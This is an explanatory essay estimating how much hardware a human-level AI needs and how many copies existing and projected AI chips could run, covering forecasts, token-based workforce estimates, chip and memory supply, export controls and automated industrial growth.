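Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks a running copy would need even less hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave 75% odds that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumed that researchers already knew how to build such an AI and had spent about three years making it efficient.

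Byrnes used the low end of Carlsmith's count of signals, with 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per signal. He then argued that a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to imitate its cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes guessed that skipping the cells might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but admitted that he gave no justification for the number. He treated 10^14 FLOP/s as a very cautious upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 graphics card performs.

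Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of learned information, the total from storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. The card can read 1,000 GB a second, so it could go through everything the AI knew 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after readers reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his odds the same, but the card has only 24 GB of memory, so a mind near the new limit would no longer fit on it.

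Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the efficiency of brains and chips, replied that graphics cards are badly suited to networks like the brain's, where each nerve cell connects to only a small share of its neighbours. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies full tables, so it would have to fill the missing connections with zeros and multiply those as well. Cannell estimated that 10^14 synapses would become at least 10^15 table entries, each processed 100 times a second. That makes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure and about a hundred H100s. He added that one such mind would need to fetch about 10^14 bytes a second from memory, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can deliver.

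Another commenter, a computer engineer, thought memory capacity was the real obstacle. With 68 trillion connections at one byte each, a brain-sized network would take up 68 TB and fill the memory of 850 H100s.

In reply to Cannell, Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for something like a single thought, and that the brain's language areas use about ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds a thought takes. If so, silicon already needs fewer operations per thought than the brain does. Cannell's estimate for GPT-3 was higher, and he concluded that GPT-3 and the brain were about equal, given the uncertainty. The two men therefore differed little on the arithmetic needed for language, and Cannell's remaining objection there was that a graphics card running one copy spends most of its time waiting for memory.

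Batching largely answers the memory-traffic objection when an owner wants many copies. If a mind needed a hundred cards because of memory traffic, those cards could run many identical instances, since the instances would share each read of the weights. The tenth copy would therefore need few additional chips, even if the first needed many. The sparse-network objection is harder to dismiss, but it applies only if a human-level AI must reproduce the brain's wiring. Forecasters have mostly favored the higher estimates. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 Metaculus forecasts was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration.

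### What the models of 2026 add

The sizes of several models that do some professional work well are now public, so we can compare their compute needs with these estimates. Epoch AI counts two FLOP per active weight for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Yotta Labs puts the active weights at 104 billion, which implies about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 35 tokens a second, one instance needs about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of an H100's compute.

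Attention and prompt processing require additional computation. In Epoch AI's pessimistic case of 128,000-token prompts, four streams of K2.6 share a GB200 chip, which can do roughly 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so each stream uses a little over half an H100. Instances of the best open models therefore use between 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP/s. This is within Carlsmith's range and at least a hundred times lower than Cannell's estimate for a brain-like network.

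This is good evidence that a wide range of skilled tasks does not require 10^17 FLOP/s, but weaker evidence about whole jobs. The developers of the strongest closed models do not publish how large those models are, and a system that could run a project for months might need a larger model or far more tokens to do the same work.

The evidence on memory suggests that a single gaming card is not enough, at least for language models. K3's weights would fill 65 RTX 4090s, and Muse Glimmer, which fits on a gaming card, has about a hundredth of K3's parameters. Byrnes would not count this against his view, because he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models are the wrong kind of system and that an undiscovered design will reach human level on about one gaming card, even for training. No existing model can test that prediction. If he is right, the computers people already own could run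 a huge number of copies. The systems that companies can build today need over a terabyte of fast memory to run the first instance, and a small fraction of a chip for each additional one.

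## How many copies could existing hardware run?

Forecasters estimate how many workers existing hardware could supply by dividing the available compute by the compute needed to match one human worker. They disagree about how much compute equals a person's day of work, and their estimates range from about a hundred thousand workers to several hundred million.

### Early estimates from training hardware

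The first forecasters started from training compute, because the chips that train a model can also run it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky supposed that a company trains the first human-level AI around 2036 using 10^30 FLOP, and that each copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The training compute could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

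Karnofsky took these figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving early. He thought her central estimates, which put its arrival later, would give even more copies. His result is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training takes. If the chips performed the 10^30 FLOP of training in 100 days, they could run over a billion such copies at once. A company that had rented the chips would have to pay again to run copies on them, but Karnofsky expected the copies to earn enough to rent more.

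The hardware that trained a model could run many copies of it because a model is trained on far more text than any worker could produce. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token and running takes 2, so the compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could generate 30 trillion.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 could run on the chips that trained it. He assumed that training used 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If GPT-4 had about 500 billion weights, each token would take 10^12 FLOP, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. That is enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

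Davidson expected the number of copies to rise with each generation. According to a rule of thumb from 2022, developers get the most from their compute when they train on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with ten times as many weights then needs ten times as many training tokens, so training it takes 100 times the compute, while running it takes only ten times as much. The chips that trained the larger model could therefore run ten times as many copies of it as the smaller model's training chips could run of the smaller model. Davidson estimated 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6 on this basis.

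Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He noted that OpenAI was charging less for GPT-4 than it had for GPT-3 at release, and assumed that the price per token of the best models would stay roughly flat, so all the extra compute would go into running more copies. He expected many millions of copies once human-level AI arrived, equivalent to perhaps 100 million people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same year that the hardware used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

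The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made a similar forecast for a model in 2030. According to *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, he expected the model to think five times as fast as a human and its developer to run at least a million copies in parallel. He estimated that the copies could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months, which would require 1.8 million copies at that speed.

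### Counting OpenAI's tokens

All of these forecasters except Davidson described systems that nobody had built. By October 2025 OpenAI was running GPT-5 for hundreds of millions of people, and Epoch AI tried to estimate how many human workers the company's output would match on tasks the model could do.

It estimated OpenAI's daily token output from both hardware and usage. For the hardware estimate, it assumed that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, some 480,000, to run models. It also assumed that chips reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed when serving users, which left about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses 50 billion to 300 billion weights for each token, which takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. OpenAI could therefore produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

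The usage calculation started from ChatGPT's daily messages, which Epoch AI projected at about 4 billion, up from 2.6 billion in June 2025. At an assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message, that made 16 trillion tokens a day, and other companies' software added perhaps 4 trillion more. Combining this total of 20 trillion with the other calculation gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. That is plausible for a company of OpenAI's size, since Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

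Converting tokens into workdays was harder. Epoch AI used thinking speed rather than typing speed, because people think far more than they write. It assumed 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, OpenAI's output of 19 trillion tokens equals the work of 80 million people. Counting only typed words, at 50 words a minute or about 32,000 tokens a day, would raise the figure to 600 million.

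But a token of GPT-5's reasoning may achieve less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 spent on METR's software tasks, for which human completion times are known. The model used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour workday. That gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined these results into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The interval is wide because the uncertainties multiply. Daily output could be several times higher or lower, and estimates of the number of tokens in a workday range from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33.

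The 7 million figure counts human workdays completed per day, not running instances, but the two numbers are close here. An output of 19 trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, enough for about 6 million streams at 35 tokens a second each. At the median, a stream running nonstop does roughly one human workday's work per day.

The estimate also covers only the chips that OpenAI used to run models. If OpenAI had stopped all training and experiments and used those chips to run models too, the same reasoning would give about 16 million workers. The median estimate is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, with an interval from fewer than one to about 600.

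Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025 were equivalent to 5 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 12.5 million H100s. As a rough guess, at that rate those chips could run about 180 million AI workers if used for nothing else, or 80 million if their owners divided them among uses as OpenAI does. The world's workforce is about 3.5 billion people.

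### The same chips, counted in brains

Forecasters often divide compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute instead. Epoch AI also did this, using Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. An output of 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equivalent to only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by its numbers it is about 60 times smaller.

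Even that overstates the difference, because the 100,000 brains would run around the clock while Epoch AI's workers put in eight hours a day. Each brain would do three workdays per day, so the chips could match about 350,000 workers, and the gap falls to a factor of 20. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would allow anything from 3,500 to 35 million workers. The two methods are consistent, but the brain-based one is less precise.

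### A workforce of researchers

A newer estimate covers only research on AI itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divided OpenAI's capacity of about 10^13 tokens a day by 5 × 10^5 tokens for a researcher's workday, and got the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. They allowed for a workday taking a tenth or ten times as many tokens, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

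This agrees with Epoch AI's result but hardly confirms it, because Chan and colleagues followed Epoch AI's method and changed only the conversion from tokens to workdays. They based the conversion on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR gave to both models and human experts. Models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens on these problems in runs of up to eight hours. A model may do less in eight hours than a researcher does, so the true number of tokens per workday could be higher.

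Chan and colleagues also assumed that an AI with the skill of an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as the models of 2026. Their estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If such a system needed 100 times as much compute for a day's work, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 200,000 researchers, which is still far more than OpenAI employs.

### Why the estimates differ

To make the estimates comparable, the table gives the compute available per day and the compute for an eight-hour workday. A copy that runs around the clock counts as three workers. Karnofsky's total is spread over a year, and the row for Chan and colleagues uses Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, which imply about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

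| Estimate | Available FLOP per day | FLOP per workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, for about 2036 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 950 million |
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 900,000 |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 350,000 |
| Chan and colleagues | 5 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 20 million |

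The available compute varies by a factor of 10,000 across the rows, and the compute per workday by a factor of about 100. Karnofsky got a thousand times as many workers as Davidson almost entirely because he assumed hardware that did not exist yet. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 start from similar amounts of hardware but differ because nobody knows how many tokens a workday takes.

The number of copies may depend on the task. Epoch AI's example is translation, which GPT-5 does with far fewer tokens than a person would need in thought. Debugging a large program can take it many more. The same 19 trillion tokens could therefore match the work of a huge number of translators or a much smaller number of engineers.

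Long tasks also slow the chips down. Most of OpenAI's tokens in 2025 went into short chats, but agents on software projects work with very long prompts. If such prompts cut output fortyfold, which is Epoch AI's pessimistic figure, the median would fall from 7 million workers to under 200,000, though the true reduction is probably much smaller. Epoch AI acknowledged that a better model would account for the chips' memory speed as well as their arithmetic speed.

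Cheaper models, by contrast, would allow more copies. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better chips. At those rates, the same money would pay for 100 times as many AI workers in eight months to two years. So far, though, users have mostly switched to newer models that think for longer instead of saving money by keeping old ones.

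### Workers who can do only some of the work

As Epoch AI said, none of these estimates means that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The number of tokens per workday comes from tasks that the model can finish. The method leaves out tasks that the model cannot do however many tokens it uses, because no number of tokens equals an hour of human work on them.

That omission still matters, though less each year. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. At a company with 20 million AI researchers and a few thousand human ones, the work that still needed humans would pile up.

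Counting workers also doesn't distinguish many average workers from a few excellent ones. Chan and colleagues note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If none of a thousand copies can solve a problem, running another thousand will not help.

### What an hour of work costs

On the tasks it can do, GPT-5 was much cheaper than a person. Epoch AI compared the two on an hour of debugging. The model needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which cost $1 to $10 at OpenAI's price of $10 per million. An hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100, or 5 to 100 times as much.

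Hardware costs alone are consistent with those prices. A rack of 72 GB200 chips does about as much arithmetic as 180 H100s, which would rent for $540 an hour at $3 each. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, the rack could sustain about 11,000 streams with short prompts, at 5 cents an hour each, or about 300 with very long prompts, at $1.80 an hour each. At 35 tokens a second, a stream would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours to write the tokens for an hour of human work, so renting the chips for that work would cost between 4 cents and about $14.

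OpenAI researchers' spending in late 2026 suggests a much higher figure. Their agents' work came to roughly $420 per eight-hour workday at list prices, or about $50 an hour, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a human engineer. These agents use more tokens because they do longer and harder tasks than an hour of debugging, run on newer models and reread long records as they go. If the $420 had gone entirely to output at GPT-5's price, each workday would have used 42 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be enough for about 450,000 workers, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

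The comparison is rough because a day of an agent's work doesn't equal a day of a person's, and hourly rates overstate the cost of an agent that works faster than a person. Still, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, three times what an engineer at $100 an hour earns in eight hours. The company evidently thinks the work is worth this expense, which is no longer trivial compared with a salary.

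Failures and checking raise the cost further. Suppose an agent costs $10 per attempt at a task that takes an engineer an hour, and succeeds half the time. If the engineer costs $75 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, each attempt costs about $29 and each success about $58. That is only about $17 less than having the engineer do the task. Nearly two thirds of the $58 pays for the engineer's time, which cheaper chips would not reduce. That time would fall if models failed less often or if a computer could check the work.

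### Would anyone want so many copies?

Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, doubts that hardware will be the main limit. He set out to estimate the number of "digital minds", AI systems that seem like persons because they have traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality, general intelligence and the ability to learn and to act in the world. This population differs from Epoch AI's workers because it includes virtual friends, tutors and computer-game characters, and leaves out programs that write code all day without seeming like a person.

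He estimated the number of digital minds from both demand and supply. For demand, he estimated when a good product might appear for each possible use, how many people might want it and how quickly they would adopt it. The medians for each use add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The averages are much higher, at 265 million and 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios have very large numbers of digital minds.

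To estimate supply, he projected the computing power of the world's AI chips, guessed what share of it would run digital minds, and divided that share by the compute one mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the chips provide 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. A small language model uses about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to process 100 tokens a second. If each digital mind needs that much and 0.01% of the world's AI compute runs them, there is room for 44 million. With Carlsmith's figure for the brain, there is room for only about 60,000.

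Shiller concluded that there will probably be enough compute for most of the digital minds that people want. People have limited time for companions, and he assumed that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week. Each friend would need chips only 1/28 of the time, so the same hardware could run many people's friends in turn. At six hours a week, the 1.34 billion minds in 2050 would use about 0.15% of the chips in his moderate scenario, even if each needed as much compute as a human brain. Expensive hardware might limit what he calls the more indulgent uses, but habit, stigma and lack of interest would limit other uses sooner.

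This argument is convincing for companions but weaker for workers, as Shiller recognised. A person wants only so many friends, but a drug company might have a use for any number of chemists, and he expected research in fields such as mathematics and biochemistry to use almost unlimited compute. Researchers and employees are among the largest groups in his mean estimates, and they are rare in his median estimates only because he thought companies might well not build them to resemble persons.

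Shiller also relied on the chip industry's record of meeting demand over the past half-century, but he noted that Nvidia had sold its entire supply of Blackwell chips for a year ahead. AI workers would also use far more hardware than AI friends, because they could run without stopping. If the 12.1 billion digital minds in his average for 2050 all worked around the clock, and each needed 10^15 FLOP/s, they would use more than a third of the world's AI chips in his moderate scenario. In the scenario he called rather conservative, they would need six times as many chips as existed.

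## How fast can more AI hardware be made?

Even if each copy becomes cheap, the number that can run at once depends on how many chips are in service. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has most of its factories in Taiwan, makes nearly all of these chips.

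### From a design to a working chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the surface and repeat this for dozens of layers, until the wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it, and one at an Intel fab weighs 165 tons. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024.

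TSMC then cuts up the wafer and joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, which consists of stacks of thin memory chips. Ordinary packaging cannot carry data between processor and memory fast enough, so TSMC sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. The finished chips go into servers, which go into a data centre with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

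The scarcest part of this chain has changed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies used almost all the world's HBM. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

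Memory is still the tightest stage of AI hardware production in late 2026. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). It has signed long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Including orders still under negotiation, its memory is effectively sold out through 2029 (이, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 사실상 완판"*, 2026). Samsung expects shortages through 2028, and Micron has buyers for over three quarters of its fiscal 2027 output (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*, 2026).

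These companies profit when buyers and investors believe that memory will stay scarce, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Their contracts are better evidence, since SK Hynix's include customer deposits and Micron's customers have pledged $32 billion. The shortage has also lasted while supply grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped (the speed at which they can read their memory) has grown by a factor of 4 to 4.5 each year.

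### How long new capacity takes

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki. A fab that TSMC began today would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Until then, supply will depend mostly on fabs that already exist or are under construction.

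TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October call with investors. Several will use the 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's new Rubin chips need. One in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Taiwan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC plans to invest between $60 billion and $64 billion this year, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

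New memory fabs are also slow to build. SK Hynix has moved up the timeline for its fabs at Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years, but warned that this would still not meet projected demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Packaging lines are quicker to add, and TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS output in 2024 and again in 2025. Chipmakers usually order EUV machines more than a year ahead, and in October TSMC's finance chief described equipment supply as tight. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for its EUV machines.

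Chipmakers can also produce more AI hardware without waiting for new buildings, by taking capacity from other products. The four big designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while makers of phones, PCs and network equipment used much of the rest. If AI companies outbid all other buyers, the same fabs could supply up to nine times as many AI processors. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre lines to the 3-nanometre process. HBM makers have less room to do this, because AI already uses almost all HBM. They have moved production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, and phones and computers now cost more to make.

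Data centres can be built much faster than fabs. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, a data centre in a disused factory in Memphis. Building a data centre from bare ground usually takes one to four years if it needs a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

Connecting a site to enough electricity can take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after its owner applied to join the grid. Some data-centre companies avoid the wait by burning gas in generators on site, but large gas turbines are scarce too. TSMC now sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres, and Wei said in October that they had found the cloud companies well prepared. But Ganglani attributes part of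 the fall in chip shares to investors' worries about bottlenecks in data-centre construction.

### Chips added and chips in service

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Since a new chip may do many times as much work as an old one, Epoch AI also converts each type into H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. Google's older TPU v5e, for example, counts as a fifth of an H100. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total shipped at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

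That total is the capacity that companies have accumulated over several years. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Quarterly shipments grew about sixfold in 2023 and have since grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which Epoch AI expresses as a doubling every nine months. The growth comes from both more chips and more powerful ones.

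Industry-wide figures for autumn 2026 are not yet available, but the trend allows a rough estimate. If growth continued at the same rate after the end of 2025, the industry would have added about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. The total stock would then be about 37 million, or 41 million if the January total left out the final quarter of 2025. Shipments of one chip, Google's TPU, support this estimate. Google shipped just under 1 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's TPU supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

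If 40 million H100-equivalents were used only to run AI workers, they could do the work of about 600 million people on tasks the models can do, at the earlier median estimate of about 15 workers per H100-equivalent. At about one worker per chip, the rate suggested by OpenAI's agents, they could do the work of about 40 million people.

If factories stopped expanding and chip output stayed at 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, a stock of 40 million would double in about 13 months, but the next doubling would take more than two years. For the number of copies to keep doubling every nine months, output would have to double every nine months too.

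The stock of H100-equivalents is also an imperfect guide to how much work copies can do, because it ignores fast memory and fast links between chips, which agents that read very long prompts depend on heavily. Using a new measure that includes both, Epoch AI found that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for H100-equivalents. Newer chips therefore recover some of the output lost to long prompts.

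### What a chip costs and how long it works

Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip, the H100, performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. That gain was unusually large, partly because newer chips use fewer bits per number, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI thinks little more can be gained this way, now that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Since the early 2010s, computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years.

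The chip is only part of the cost. In mid-2026 the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It had the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion and could draw 1.1 gigawatts, which is $50,000 and about 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. Spread over five years of continuous use, the construction cost is $1.14 an hour per H100-equivalent. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 13 cents an hour.

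Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running a copy, so doubling its price would raise the total by only about a tenth. Power limits copying mainly through delay, because chips can't run until they have electricity.

The owner also has to replace the chips. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Many chips then run models for years more, though experts disagree about how long they last. If they last five years on average, an owner who wants to keep a fixed number of copies running must replace a fifth of the hardware each year. Moving the weights file to a new disk, by contrast, costs a few hundred dollars.

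The need to replace old chips also limits the total stock. If factories made a steady 36 million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasted five years, the stock could never exceed 180 million. In practice, new chips would be better than the ones they replace, since on the long-term trend the same money buys about four times as much computation after five years.

### How long the doubling can last

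If the capacity added each year is 2.5 times the previous year's while computation per dollar improves by only a third, spending on chips must nearly double every year. The market research firm IDC forecasts slower growth, with AI infrastructure investment rising from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion in 2029, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. At that rate, investment would grow by about a third a year, and the capacity added each year would double about every 15 months instead of every nine.

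The largest buyers are also running short of their own money. In June, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending beyond that cash flow has to be funded by borrowing or outside investors. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak despite record profits, because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

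Electricity use grows almost as fast as spending. A current Nvidia chip draws about 1,000 watts and does the work of about 2.5 H100s, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it. The 9 million H100-equivalents added in the third quarter would then need about 7 gigawatts. New chips do more work per watt, but Epoch AI found that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant. If spending nearly doubled each year for three more years, the chips added in the final year would need almost 200 gigawatts, about two fifths of the average output of all American power stations.

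This is physically possible, but American utilities have not expanded at anything like that rate in decades. Growth is therefore more likely than not to slow from nine-month doublings within a few years, unless AI earns enough to pay for a very large expansion of power supply.

### Who can get the chips

A country that has a model's weights but few chips can run few copies of it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit China's AI industry. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and loosened them later that year. A January 2026 rule allows exports of the more powerful H200, up to half the number sold in the United States. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of HBM and EUV machines, which makes it harder for China to produce its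 own chips.

These rules have had an effect. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, had to use a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

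Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. At about $25,000 each, 660,000 H100s would be worth $16.5 billion. In standard eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, they would weigh over 10,000 tonnes. Smuggling on this scale suggests that export controls slow the movement of chips and raise their price but cannot stop it.

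Governments can also restrict model files, as long as the developer keeps the weights private. The United States placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Anthropic runs the model on its own and its partners' machines, so it can refuse customers. Moonshot cannot do this with Kimi K3, because its weights are public. Unlike a smuggled chip, a leaked file could be copied to every data centre in the world.

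### Could AI build its own hardware?

All these build times assume that people do most of the work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought asked what would happen if human-level AI took over design, management and eventually labour. In the first stage, AI would direct human workers step by step, which Davidson and Hadshar thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories using current technology could build a full copy of themselves, robots included, about once a year. In the last stage, machines that assemble things at the scale of molecules might double in number in days or weeks.

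Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure of about a year by a more detailed route. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and equipment it holds. If robots do all the labour, they are simply another product that industry makes. The largest possible growth rate *g* is then the one at which

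*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *A* gives the inputs and replacement equipment that each unit of output uses up, and *B* gives the additional equipment that each extra unit of output requires. In a one-product version, machines worth $100 might make $70 worth of new machines a year beyond what wears out. If all of these go straight to work making more machines, the stock doubles in about a year.

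People today consume about four fifths of what they produce rather than reinvesting it, because extra factories are useless without extra workers. Binder found that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output. Chips and robots make up so little of the economy's output that growth would hardly slow even if they cost ten times as much.

The early stages would be slower, because industry would first have to build the robots. Binder estimated that overall output would take several years to double, and that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He thought robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an earlier essay, is more optimistic about robots, estimating that their population would double in a matter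 of months, because a machine that quickly pays for itself attracts outside investment. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and earns back its price in six weeks.

Sceptics answer that building robots is the easy part, because industry can't keep doubling their number without also doubling the mines, smelters, power stations and machine tools needed to make them. A new mine can take three years to build. Even at 15% growth a year, a rate China's industry reached during its boom, output takes five years to double. Supporters reply that companies can start many mines at once, so long construction times delay growth but don't stop it.

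Both sides are partly right, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose each new machine starts work only *L* years after companies commit the resources to build it, and let *r* be the growth rate without any delay. The actual rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *r* × exp(−*gL*)

If the economy would double every year without delays, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time to about 19 months. This is close to Binder's finding that the doubling time stays well under two years even with construction lags. A four-year delay, typical of a TSMC fab, lengthens the doubling time to about 33 months. The economy would still grow about 29% a year, nearly twice as fast as China's industry did during its boom.

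Chips may be the hardest thing for an automated industry to copy. A few companies have the know-how, and rivals with plenty of money have struggled for years to match TSMC. AI engineers might learn faster than human ones, but they would still have to wait for each experiment, because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab. Binder's tables measure the cost of production but not the time it takes to learn how to make something.

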